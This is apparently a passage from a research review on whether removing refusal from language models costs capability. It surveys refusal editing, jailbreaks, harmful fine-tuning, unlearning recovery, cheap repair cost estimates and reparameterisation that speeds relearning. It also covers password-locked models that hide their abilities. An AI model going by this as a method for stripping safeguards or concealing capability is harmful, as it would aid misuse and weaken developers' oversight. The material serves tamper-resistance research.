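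Several features of the experiment also make the loss hard to interpret. The researchers chose each edit for its effect on refusal and for leaving the model able to finish coherent answers. They did not search for the edit that best preserved test scores, so the measured losses are upper bounds on the removal loss and may be well above it. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth more than 3 points. The researchers also don't report these scores for a control with an unrelated edit of similar strength.

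Some of the loss may also come from unfinished answers. After the edit, all four models more often ran out of space before they finished reasoning about harmful requests, and a few chains of reasoning turned into endless loops or gibberish. The share of unfinished reasoning rose from 0.5 to 2.7 percent in Qwen3-8B and from 2.4 to 4.1 percent in GPT-OSS-20B. A second version of the edit left 39.9 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning unfinished, but the researchers used the first version for the capability tests. If models also ran out of space more often on mathematics problems, which take longer to solve, their scores could fall without any loss of mathematical ability.

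Young's later study doesn't show whether harder tests would have exposed more damage in its 42 models, because Young switched off extended reasoning even in models that normally use it. The two studies also differ in their models, edits and tests. A better comparison would run easy and hard tests on the same set of edited models, with reasoning on and off, and include versions with an unrelated edit. For now, the average losses Young found, a few points at most, are best read as losses on short tasks.

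### Models trained to explain their refusals

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (May 2025), Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology tried to change how closely refusal is tied to everything else a model does. They suspected that refusals are easy to edit out because they are short, similar apologies, which a model can produce with only a narrow internal signal.

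They therefore used GPT-4o to write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful requests. Each reply began with a neutral overview of the topic, followed by a refusal and the ethical reasons for it. For example, a model asked about forging the sender of an email would explain what email spoofing is and why criminals use it before refusing to help. The researchers added 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers to keep the models useful, and fine-tuned three chat models on the mixture. They then edited the weights of both the original and fine-tuned models to remove refusal, and measured how often each model refused 550 harmful questions.

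| Model | Refusals before edit (%) | Refusals after edit (%) | MMLU before edit | MMLU after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, ordinary | 100.0 | 20.7 | 47.5 | 46.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, explained refusals | 100.0 | 92.7 | 46.4 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, ordinary | 93.1 | 15.1 | 65.6 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, explained refusals | 100.0 | 90.9 | 65.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, ordinary | 93.8 | 13.6 | 60.9 | 59.6 |
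| Qwen2.5 1.5B, explained refusals | 100.0 | 96.7 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

After the edit, the retrained models still refused more than 90 percent of the time, while the ordinary ones fell to between 14 and 21 percent. Two of the three retrained models also lost much more on MMLU than their ordinary versions did. The retrained Llama 2 lost 4.6 points, compared with 0.7 for the ordinary one, and the smaller Qwen lost 5.2, compared with 1.3. The larger Qwen lost only 0.5 points when retrained, less than the 1.6 that its ordinary version lost.

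Other measures of damage are also mixed. Every edited ordinary model still wrote fully coherent replies. Among the retrained models, the share of coherent replies fell to 89.1 percent in Llama 2 and stayed above 96 percent in the two Qwen models. The smaller retrained Qwen became much worse at predicting web text. Its perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts worse, rose from 26.7 to 49.5, while the ordinary version's rose from 24.1 to 24.7. But in Llama 2, perplexity rose more in the ordinary model (by 4.4) than in the retrained one (by 3.4).

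Abu Shairah and colleagues interpret the greater losses as a sign that refusal has become more intertwined with the model's general functioning. This may have happened because each training reply put useful information about a topic next to the refusal, much as the rewritten pages in SafeLM's training data put facts next to moral judgments. A refusal that begins with an explanation has to use the general skill of explaining a topic.

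However, these losses don't show how much capability the retrained models would lose if refusal were removed, because the edits didn't remove it. One edited model scored 4.6 points lower but still refused 92.7 percent of harmful requests. The loss from removing refusal could be much larger than 5 points if it required further damaging edits, or much smaller if a different edit could remove refusal with little effect on capability.

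The edit may have damaged competence in the retrained models because refusal and competence had become entangled, but its failure also suggests that it may have missed refusal and altered something else. Editing shrank the distance between the average internal representations of harmful and harmless requests by 26 to 38 percent in the ordinary models, but by only 10 to 18 percent in the retrained ones. It evidently removed less of what separates the two kinds of request in the retrained models.

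The researchers tried many versions of the edit on each retrained model and kept those that left at least 70 percent of replies coherent. Among these, versions that lowered refusal further also tended to lower MMLU scores and raise perplexity. This too favors entanglement, because if the edits were only missing their target, there would be no obvious reason for the more successful ones to do more damage. However, all of these versions belong to one class of edit, so the trade-off is weak evidence of what an attacker with a wider choice of edits would lose.

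The experiment also lacks a control to isolate the effect of the explanations. The retrained models had an extra round of fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, and the ordinary ones did not. A third group, fine-tuned on the same requests with short refusals, would show whether the explanations mattered or whether any extra safety training would have had a similar effect.

Even if the researchers' interpretation is right, it only partly supports the case for safety pretraining. It would mean that the way a model learns to refuse can tie refusal to competence, as supporters hope the SafeLM recipe does. But these models had already finished pretraining, as SmolLM2 had when it learned from SafeLM. The larger Qwen model also kept nearly all its refusals and nearly all its competence, so its refusals were durable without any sign that they were tied to competence.

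### Editing refusal out of SafeLM

Agnihotri and colleagues tested the claim about pretraining most directly, by editing versions of SafeLM. They ran no capability benchmark, so their results can't be used to estimate how much capability an attacker would lose by removing the refusals that survived under the full recipe.

The closest thing to a capability measure is the refusal rate on the 50 harmless prompts. It stayed low after editing, so the edited models still answered ordinary questions. But the researchers did not grade the answers, and a model that had lost most of its factual knowledge could also have had a low refusal rate.

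The refusal measurements are fairly trustworthy. Two people labeled each model's replies to ten of the prompts and agreed in 195 of 200 cases, and the automatic judge, ChatGPT-5, matched them closely. But 50 harmful prompts per model is a small sample. If a model refuses 45 of them, its true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 96 percent, so small differences between versions of the recipe may not be real.

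A larger uncertainty is whether the edit was strong enough, since Qwen3 lost no refusals under the same settings. Later results suggest that the edit was too weak and that Qwen3 is not unusually resistant. Agnihotri and colleagues used a version of Qwen3 with 14 billion weights. With an 8-billion-weight version, Yamaguchi and colleagues reduced refusals from 60.0 to 7.5 percent, and Young's 2025 study reduced them to 25 of 100 harmful requests. The two sizes could differ, but a better edit would probably have worked on the larger one too.

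The same could be true of SafeLM, but comparing it with the most similar models gives a reason not to dismiss the result. SmolLM2, which has the same architecture and size, lost many of its refusals under the same edit, and so did the version of SafeLM trained on raw web text. The edit can therefore work on this kind of network, and something in SafeLM's full training recipe made it less effective. Adding just the refusal dialogues or just the warning markers to the rewritten pages also helped the model keep its refusals.

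No one has measured how the recipe changed the amount of capability lost when refusal is removed. The retrained Llama 2 and the larger retrained Qwen both kept refusing after the edit, but Llama 2 lost competence and Qwen lost almost none. SafeLM may resemble either one. Testing SafeLM's abilities before and after this edit would show which one it resembles, but to measure the capability lost by removing refusal, researchers would first have to find an edit that makes SafeLM stop refusing.

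## Why the loss depends on the method of removal

Methods that remove the same refusals can differ greatly in how much capability they cost, and entanglement can explain only the part of the loss that no method avoids. To separate the two parts, write the loss under a method m as

loss(m) = T + D(m).

The total loss is T + D(m), where T is the loss that comes from the tie between safety and capability, and D(m) is any further damage done by method m. T depends only on the model, so it is the same for every method. D(m) can be negative only if the method also teaches the model something. Suppose two methods both remove refusal completely, but one lowers the model's score by 25 points and the other by 2. If neither method taught the model anything, T is at most 2 points, so the first method did at least 23 points of further damage.

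The average loss is a poor guide to T. Suppose that T is zero and that each method's damage is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 30 points. The average loss is then about 15 points however many methods researchers try. The expected lowest loss among n methods is 30/(n + 1), which is 3 points for nine methods and 1 point for 29. If T were 10, the average would rise to 25, and the lowest loss among many methods would be close to 10. Evidence of entanglement would therefore be a lowest loss that stays above zero as researchers try more methods.

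### The jailbreak tax

Some of the clearest measurements of how much methods differ come from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, defined the cost of a jailbreak as

tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy after a successful jailbreak) / baseline accuracy.

The second accuracy counts only the questions the model answered. Llama 3.1 70B normally solves 93.9 percent of the GSM8K school mathematics problems. Suppose it has learned to refuse such problems, and a jailbreak gets it to answer 600 out of 1,000, with 450 correct. Its accuracy after the jailbreak is 450/600, or 75 percent, so the tax is (93.9 − 75)/93.9, or about 20 percent. The 400 remaining refusals make the jailbreak less reliable, but they don't count as lost mathematical ability. The formula has a weakness, because the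 600 answered problems may be easier or harder than average, while the baseline covers all the problems.

Measuring this loss on real harmful requests is hard because grading a bomb design takes expertise and outsiders rarely have an unguarded copy of the model for comparison. Nikolić and colleagues therefore taught models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, including biology and mathematics questions, using either a standing instruction or fine-tuning on sample refusals. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 70B refused 95.5 percent of the mathematics problems. The researchers could then compare the answers it gave once its refusals were bypassed with those it gave before it learned to refuse.

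The researchers also tested refusals that a developer had trained into a model. They reworded math problems to be about subjects such as bombs and drug trafficking, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8 percent of them. Strange wording alone could make a problem harder, so they kept only the problems that the model could solve when they were about unicorns or magic potions instead.

The researchers tried eight kinds of attack. The worst reduced accuracy on mathematics by up to 92 percent, which would take a model from 93.9 percent to about 7.5 percent. Fine-tuning the same models to answer again caused almost no loss of accuracy, as did some of the prompts. Attacks with similar success rates often reduced accuracy by very different amounts. On the reworded problems, Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26 percent of its accuracy, even though some of the jailbreaks got an answer more than 99 percent of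 the time.

If learning to refuse mathematics had tied refusal to mathematical ability, fine-tuning the refusals away should have reduced that ability too. It barely did, so T was probably close to zero and nearly all of the 92 percent came from the method. Learning to refuse had not damaged the models either. A Llama model scored 83.6 percent on humanities and social science questions before it was fine-tuned to refuse mathematics and 84.6 percent afterward.

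The experiment is good evidence that a very large loss can occur without entanglement, but it has two limitations. The fine-tuning used correct answers to the kind of question that the model had learned to refuse, so it could have repaired some damage and hidden a small tie. This makes no difference to an attacker, but it matters to someone studying the inside of the model. The refusals were also added late and covered a single subject, which made a deep tie unlikely, so the experiment doesn't show that a safety-pretrained model would have no entanglement.

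A more direct check is to test jailbreaks where there is no refusal to overcome. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model whose makers had trained away its safety behavior. The jailbreaks that were best at getting ordinary models to comply tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. The researchers also added the same jailbreaks to 171 harmless MMLU questions and gave them to GPT-4o. Again, the jailbreaks that overcame the most refusals elsewhere tended to lower the score most. Neither test required a model to give up any safe behavior, so the losses came from the prompts making the questions harder to answer, not from a tie between safety and capability.

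### More capable models lose less

Nikolić and colleagues found that larger models did not lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Most attacks reduced Llama 3.1's accuracy about as much at 405 billion weights as at 8 billion. By May 2026 there was evidence that more capable models do lose less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models, using five sets of biology questions. They tried each jailbreak with ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a careful attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 percent of its baseline accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7 percent when allowed to think for as long as possible.

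Most of the loss in Opus 4.6 came from one test, a set of DNA cloning problems that take many steps to solve, where jailbreaking lowered its accuracy from 97.0 to 73.2 percent. Its loss on the other four tests averaged about 3.5 percent. Longer thinking made the jailbroken model more useful to an attacker by raising its score on the cloning problems from 62.7 to 73.2 percent, but the measured loss still grew because the baseline score rose more, from 75.8 to 97.0 percent.

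The loss still depended on the method. The strongest jailbreak in the study reduced Opus 4.6's performance by about 2 percent, roughly a quarter of the average loss. Zhu and colleagues found no relationship between how well versions of this jailbreak evaded Anthropic's safeguards and how much they damaged the model's answers, so an attacker could improve the evasion without losing more capability.

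Jailbreaks impaired reasoning more than recall. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8 percent on GPQA Diamond, the science test where reasoning before answering helped most, and 12.0 percent on a test of biological knowledge where it hardly helped. This fits the earlier calculation in which small errors accumulate over a long answer. The researchers treat the pattern as suggestive because they had only five tests, which also differed in other ways.

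In a preliminary experiment, a "helpful-only" version of Opus 4.6, which complies with harmful requests even without a jailbreak, was tested on longer biology tasks that involved using tools and delegating work to other agents. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40 percent. Since the model had little or no safe behavior to overcome, the loss must have come mainly from the jailbreak prompts themselves, as with Dolphin. The result is therefore not evidence that safe behavior and competence depend on each other.

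These jailbreak results are indirect evidence about removal. A prompt bypasses the safe behavior without changing the weights, so the model will refuse as usual in the next conversation. The biology questions were also harmless, and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't defeat Anthropic's current safeguards. A low jailbreak tax therefore can't show that safety and capability are separate inside Claude, because even if they were closely tied, a prompt could bypass the safe behavior without disturbing either.

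The low tax limits how much protection entanglement could provide. An attacker who can get nearly all of a model's capability with a prompt has no need to remove its safe disposition, so the damage from removing it would not deter them. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on a loss of capability when arguing that a model is safe to release.

### Fine-tuning that leaves the model useful

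Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can test removal itself. TamperBench limits the loss in MMLU-Pro score to a tenth. When Hossain and colleagues instead chose the version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful, regardless of capability, full fine-tuning lowered its score from 59 to 18 percent. Guessing would score about 10 percent, since each question has ten options. Within the limit, a different kind of fine-tuning still brought the model to 0.89 on the harmfulness scale.

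Qwen3-8B lost 41 points without the condition, but could lose at most about 6 with it. An attacker willing to accept a harmfulness score of 0.89 could therefore have avoided at least 35 of those 41 points. A researcher who ran only the more destructive attack could have wrongly concluded that this additional loss was necessary to remove safety.

Models that became more harmful tended to lose more capability, but the trade-off was weak. Across 48 combinations of models and attacks, the rank correlation between the change in MMLU-Pro score and the change in harmfulness was −0.39, where −1 would mean that a larger increase in harmfulness always came with a larger loss of capability. Allowing a capability loss of 20 percent instead of 10 also made some models more harmful, most clearly the Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion weights. Entanglement could cause this trade-off, but so could heavier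 training that damages the whole model.

The most effective attack also varied by model. One kind of fine-tuning produced the highest harmfulness score in 14 of the 21 models, and other attacks scored higher in the remaining seven. Someone who tested only that kind of fine-tuning would have overestimated how well those seven models resist tampering.

Poor measurement can make a model that has lost capability appear to have lost safety too, as if the two were entangled. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on ordinary tasks and then gave them 1,840 unsafe requests. Some models trained on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions answered almost every request with one letter or one word. Llama Guard, a model that grades the safety of other models' answers, marked many of these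 replies as unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone commit a crime.

A model that can no longer answer open questions can be mistaken for one that has lost its safety and capability together, as entanglement predicts. Any report that removing safety damaged a model therefore needs evidence that the model then gave useful answers to harmful requests.

A well-funded attacker may be able to avoid most of the damage to capability. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imitated an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, they gave it more reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the researchers report that this approach can preserve performance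 on benchmarks such as GPQA.

Because of this, the losses that Yamaguchi and colleagues found in edited reasoning models, including the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, are weaker evidence of entanglement. The two GPT-OSS models differ in size, so the comparison isn't exact. But if OpenAI could remove refusal from the larger one without a similar loss, at least some of the damage to the smaller one probably came from the edit.

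### Accuracy times compliance

A model is dangerous only if it both knows the answer to a harmful request and is willing to give it. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, therefore multiply two measurements:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

The safety gap is how much the product of a model's accuracy and compliance changes when someone removes the model's safeguards. Accuracy is the model's score on WMDP, a set of harmless multiple-choice questions that test knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Compliance is the share of dangerous open-ended requests that the model answers. For example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.73 on the biology questions and complied with practically none of the dangerous biology requests, so the product was practically zero. Fine-tuning on a small harmful dataset left its accuracy at 0.73 but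 raised its compliance to 0.73, so the product rose to 0.53.

The researchers also asked each model 100 ordinary trivia questions and had another model grade the answers. The table shows the biology results for five Llama models, with answer quality on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Weights | Accuracy × compliance, original | Accuracy × compliance, fine-tuned | Answer quality, original | Answer quality, fine-tuned | Answer quality, refusal edited out |
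|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| 3 billion | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 8 billion | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 405 billion | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.92 | not tested |

These results are the most direct evidence that the method determines the loss, because Dombrowski and colleagues changed the weights of the same models in two ways. Fine-tuning reduced answer quality by 13 to 23 points in the four smaller models, while refusal editing changed it by no more than 2 points. Refusal editing was also more thorough. At 8 billion weights, the edited model complied with 98 percent of the dangerous biology requests, compared with 73 percent for the fine-tuned model. On this test, T can be only a point or two for these models, so most of the loss under fine-tuning must have another cause.

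The loss also depended on the training data. Qwen2.5 7B lost 16 points of answer quality after training on 1,000 safe examples, but only 5 after training on the small harmful dataset. The harmful dataset removed more refusals: the model complied with 98 percent of the biology requests, compared with 91 percent after training on the safe examples. If the loss came from removing refusal, the harmful dataset should have caused a larger loss.

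The product is an imperfect measure of what an attacker gains. Each WMDP question has four options, so a model that complied with every request but guessed every answer would still score about 0.25. The accuracy test also uses the model's highest-probability answer letter, even if the model would have written something else. This separates knowledge from willingness to answer, but it can miss damage to the model's writing. Fine-tuning changed the five models' biology accuracy by no more than 0.01, while the quality of their written answers fell.

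### What size means for entanglement

The safety gap roughly doubled with size, from 0.32 in the smallest Llama model to 0.65 in the largest. Larger models have more knowledge, and they also complied more often after fine-tuning. The growth wasn't perfectly steady, because the original 70-billion-weight model already complied with 18 percent of the dangerous biology requests, which left a smaller gap. An attacker therefore gains more from removing a larger model's safeguards, but could still lose a larger share of the model's ability, so the growing gap doesn't by itself count against entanglement.

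The changes in answer quality are more relevant and suggest that larger models lose less. Fine-tuning lowered answer quality by 22 points at 1 billion weights, 23 at 8 billion, 13 at 70 billion and 5 at 405 billion. Shi and colleagues detected no loss when they edited refusal out of a model with 320 billion weights. In preliminary tests, Hossain and colleagues found larger models about as easy to tamper with as smaller ones, or easier. One attack brought Llama 3 70B to a harmfulness score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version.

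Small models can appear more resistant than they are. After malicious attacks, the base version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights averaged 0.76 on harmfulness, and the version with 8 billion averaged 0.84. They refused about equally often, in 12 and 10 percent of cases respectively. The smaller model scored lower mainly because its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing.

Larger networks might lose less because they have more dimensions in which to keep refusal separate from other skills, so changing one is less likely to disturb the other. But the trend could also come from the tests. The largest Llama model started at 0.97 on the trivia questions, so those questions may be too easy to reveal moderate damage. Long reasoning tasks might still show a loss, as they did for the jailbroken Claude models. The researchers also fine-tuned the largest Llama model with a somewhat different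 setup from the others, which could have contributed to the trend.

If the trend is real, testing entanglement only in small models could mislead researchers. SafeLM and the models from Tice and colleagues are small, so a large removal loss in either might come from crowding in a small network and disappear in a model large enough to be dangerous. The loss might instead grow with size, because a larger model might connect early moral lessons to more of what it knows. The existing evidence on size doesn't rule this out, since it all comes from models trained without safety pretraining. To find out, researchers would need to train safety-pretrained models at several sizes and find the least damaging removal method for each. The claim would matter for frontier models only if the loss under that method stayed large as the models grew.

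## How cheaply lost capability can be restored

Even if every way of removing safe behavior damaged a model, an attacker could repair the damage by training the model on ordinary text, mathematics and code until its scores recovered. Such material is harmless and easy to find, and the training may take little compute. This possibility is the main objection to step 4 of the argument.

Ordinary models lose almost no capability when fine-tuned carefully, so they hardly need repair. The objection matters for a model whose safety is much more entangled with its capability, but nobody seems to have built such a model and tried to repair it. The best evidence therefore comes from models that researchers damaged for other reasons.

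### Why relearning is usually cheaper than learning

Pretraining starts from random weights, so the model has to learn everything, including spelling and grammar. A damaged model retains most of what it learned. If it has lost some of its arithmetic ability, it can probably still parse a problem and identify the numbers, so retraining only has to rebuild or reconnect the part that failed.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They counted the training steps that BERT-Tiny, a miniature language model from Google, needed to recognize two categories of news story. The pretrained model needed about 75 steps, while the same network with random weights had not succeeded after 1,000.

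They also taught the model the two categories and then trained it to forget them. Relearning took 252 steps on average, far fewer than the random network needed but more than three times as many as the model that had never learned the categories needed. Training a model to forget something can apparently make it slower to learn than if it had never known it. The comparison is rough, though, because the model that had never learned the categories was also much worse at recognizing other kinds of story.

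The attacker also has good training data available. Ordinary text and large collections of solved mathematics and programming problems are public, and stronger models can generate more. The most convenient source may be the original, undamaged model, which refuses harmful requests but still answers harmless ones. De la Fuente and Conmy's Qwen models regained their science scores by training on answers from the original Qwen, which suggests that this would work well.

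### Models damaged by pruning

Pruning means deleting part of a network so that it is smaller and needs less compute to run. Engineers usually retrain the model briefly afterwards, so there are many measurements of how much lost ability retraining restores.

In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) deleted half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Its average accuracy on eight tests of common sense, science and reading fell from 74.0 to 35.4 percent, close to the roughly 34 percent expected from guessing. Retraining the pruned model on 10 billion tokens raised its accuracy to 61.9 percent, recovering about two thirds of the loss. A network of the same shape trained from random weights on the same number of tokens reached only 49.8 percent.

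The score just after the damage was a poor guide to how well a model would recover. Xu and colleagues also pretrained an 8-billion-weight model, which scored 68.6 percent, and halved its size in several ways. One method left it at 33.5 percent, no better than guessing, and another left it at 63.3 percent. After 50 billion tokens of retraining, the first version scored 66.3 percent and the second 65.9 percent. A large loss of capability after removing safe behavior could be equally misleading if nobody has tried to repair the model.

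Lighter damage takes much less work to repair. *LLM-Pruner* (2023) describes a repair that used 50,000 text samples and took about two and a half hours on one consumer graphics card. With 2.59 million samples, the pruned model came within 0.89 percent of the original's performance. In *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation* (2025), deleting half the weights of a 7-billion-weight Llama model lowered its score from 59.99 to 54.09 percent, and repair raised it to 58.83 percent.

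*PERP* (2023) reports that retraining as little as 0.05 percent of a model's weights can undo much of the damage from pruning. That small a share of the weights could not store much of what the model seemed to have lost, so most of the ability must have survived in the other weights, in a form the damaged network could not use properly.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*. They deleted layers from models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights, then retrained each model on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, using one graphics chip per experiment. They chose which layers to delete either by careful measurement or by a simple rule: drop the deepest layers, except the last. Before retraining, Llama 2 70B's answers quickly became near-random as the simple rule removed more layers. After retraining, the two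 methods gave similar results. The researchers took this as strong evidence that retraining repairs the join between the remaining layers rather than teaching the model new knowledge.

Retraining a damaged model has no advantage over starting again if the damage is severe enough. When Xu and colleagues kept only 2 of their model's 32 layers, retraining on 50 billion tokens brought it to 48.1 percent, while training a random network of the same shape brought that network to 48.3. *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a milder version of this pattern in models that read images as well as text. When researchers removed up to 45 percent of the language model's weights, retraining on a twentieth of the data gave over 90 percent of the performance achieved with the full dataset. More heavily pruned models needed far more data. The strong version of the claim holds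 only if removing safety causes severe damage.

Pruning is an imperfect stand-in for safety removal. It permanently deletes weights, whereas a model that has lost its refusals still has all its weights and so has more capacity to recover. But pruning methods are designed to remove the parts that matter least to the model's performance. If safety were entangled with competence, removing it would damage parts the model relies on heavily, and those might be harder to rebuild.

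### Hidden skills and unlearned knowledge

An ability can disappear from a model's answers without being damaged. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning, without using the password.

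On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, one good example was often enough to recover most of the skill. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, recovery took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single-letter answer gives a model much less information than a worked solution. Examples from one subject also tended to restore performance on others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

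Recovery depended on the quality of the examples. When a weaker model wrote them, the locked model outperformed that model but often stayed well below its own hidden ability. When the strong model it had learned to imitate wrote them, the locked model recovered almost completely. An attacker who used the original release to write the examples would be in a similar position.

In one of these experiments, which bears directly on pretraining, Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models, with 18 million weights, on a toy task. Some learned the password rule from the beginning, and others learned it only after they had learned the task. The first group took two to four times as much data to unlock. The rule is a kind of disposition, so this is some evidence that a disposition lasts longer when a model learns it early. But both groups needed little data, and every model eventually lost the rule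 but kept its skill.

Password-locked models probably make recovery look easier than it would be after real damage, because the hidden skill is intact and a simple rule switches it off. A harder test is unlearning, which is training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight unlearning methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama 3 8B. The original model answered 70 percent of a set of biology questions correctly. After unlearning, the best version from each method scored between 24 and 32 percent, where random guessing would score 25 percent. For every method that had kept the model useful, fine-tuning for at most 16 steps on at most 128 examples restored more than 30 percentage points. For six of the eight methods,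 a single step restored more than 25 points.

The most resistant model never scored above 36 percent on the biology questions, but it could barely hold a conversation. It scored 0.12 on a test of open-ended answers where the lowest possible score is 0.10, so an attacker would have had little reason to want it. Che and colleagues worked with only one base model. Unlearning also has a narrow target, while the damage from removing safety might be more diffuse. Still, their results show that a model that scores no better than guessing can be a few training steps away from regaining its old ability.

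### What a repair might cost

A standard rule of thumb gives the computation needed to train a model:

computation ≈ 6 × weights × tokens.

For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to calculate how the weight should change.

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens before post-training. One of these models took about 20,000 H100 hours and cost about $35,000. If an attacker repaired such a model with 300 million tokens of ordinary text, the repair would take about 0.055 percent of the original computation, since computation is proportional to the number of tokens for a model of fixed size. The repair would therefore take about 11 H100 hours and cost about $19.

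The figure of 300 million tokens is an assumption, because nobody has measured how many tokens it takes to repair a model that lost capability along with its safety. The next table shows the cost for other token counts. Gromov and colleagues used the smallest count, and Xu and colleagues used the two largest to retrain models that had lost half their weights.

| Repair tokens | Share of training computation | H100 hours | Cost |
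|---|---|---|---|
| 164 million | 0.03% | 6 | $10 |
| 300 million | 0.055% | 11 | $19 |
| 10 billion | 1.8% | 364 | $640 |
| 50 billion | 9.1% | 1,818 | $3,200 |

The share depends only on the number of tokens, because the number of weights cancels out. The total cost grows with the size of the model, so the same repair would cost about ten times as much for a model with 70 billion weights. The estimates exclude the removal itself, failed attempts, data preparation and the attacker's time. A realistic total could easily be ten times higher.

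Even so, the weak version of the claim looks fragile. A hobbyist could afford a repair in the first two rows, and a small group could afford the last. Entanglement would offer lasting protection only if the damage remained after tens of billions of tokens of training.

### Missing knowledge is a different barrier

A well-known result seems to contradict this estimate. In *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI trained models of the same size on the same amount of text, after removing biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. The stronger of its two filters removed about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. Filtering did not affect the models' general abilities, and the filtered models withstood fine-tuning on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens.

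Training on 300 million tokens might repair an entangled model even if it is not enough to overcome filtering. A filtered model never learned the dangerous material, so the attacker has to supply the missing facts. An entangled model did learn arithmetic before the removal disturbed it, and some of what it learned probably survived.

The attackers also need different data. EleutherAI concedes that 300 million tokens is not a large amount, and that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more at little extra cost. It expects the main obstacle to be getting good data, and notes that the WMDP questions and their accompanying documents, which cover chemical and cyber weapons as well as biology, cost over $200,000 to produce. Arithmetic exercises, by contrast, are free. An attacker also can't use a filtered model's original release as a teacher, because that release lacked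 the same knowledge.

The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for propensities such as toxicity or willingness to comply. A model needs specific facts to explain a laboratory technique, but not to agree to a request. Even for knowledge, filtering has limits, since the filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt. No defense in the study withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant documents.

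### Why training steps are a poor measure

Rosati and colleagues question whether figures such as 10,000 steps measure durability at all. They define recovery time for a particular attack, starting from the released weights, as

τ = the smallest t for which the expected value of L(θ_t) is at most ε.

Here θ_t is the model's weights after t training steps, L is its error on the material the attacker wants it to learn, and ε is the error the attacker will accept. The expected value averages over random factors, such as the order of the examples. To guarantee a minimum recovery time, a developer has to consider the fastest attack available rather than a typical one.

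In the simplest case, each step removes a fixed fraction q of the remaining error. If the error starts at L₀, the recovery time is

τ = log(L₀/ε) / −log(1 − q), rounded up.

Suppose that the error starts at 100 times the acceptable level and that each step removes 1 percent of the remaining error. Recovery then takes 459 steps. Halving the starting error would reduce that to 390, while doubling the rate to 2 percent per step would reduce it to 228. How fast a model learns therefore matters more than how badly it does at first, which may partly explain why Xu and colleagues' most damaged model recovered so well.

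How fast a model learns depends partly on which weights it uses to produce its answers. For example, a model that multiplies its input by a × b gives the same answers whether a and b are both 1, or a is 4 and b is ¼. But training adjusts a and b separately, and for a given step size, the change in their product after one small step is proportional to a² + b². That is 2 in the first version and about 16 in the second, so the second initially learns about eight times as fast. The weights of a large language model can be rewritten in a similar way, without changing any of its answers and without extra data or training.

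Rosati and colleagues tried this on EleutherAI's models. They trained filtered and unfiltered versions on about 1,200 multiple-choice biology questions for 293 steps and tested them on 100 other questions. The table shows the median number of steps and the average accuracies over three runs of each version.

| Model | Steps to reach 60% on training questions | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, new questions |
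|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rewriting the filtered model erased its measured resistance on the training questions. Rewriting the unfiltered model, which had been trained on all the dangerous text, made it look more resistant than the filtered one. After BERT-Tiny had forgotten the news categories, an equivalent version of it relearned them in 25 steps instead of 280, though the researchers made this comparison only once.

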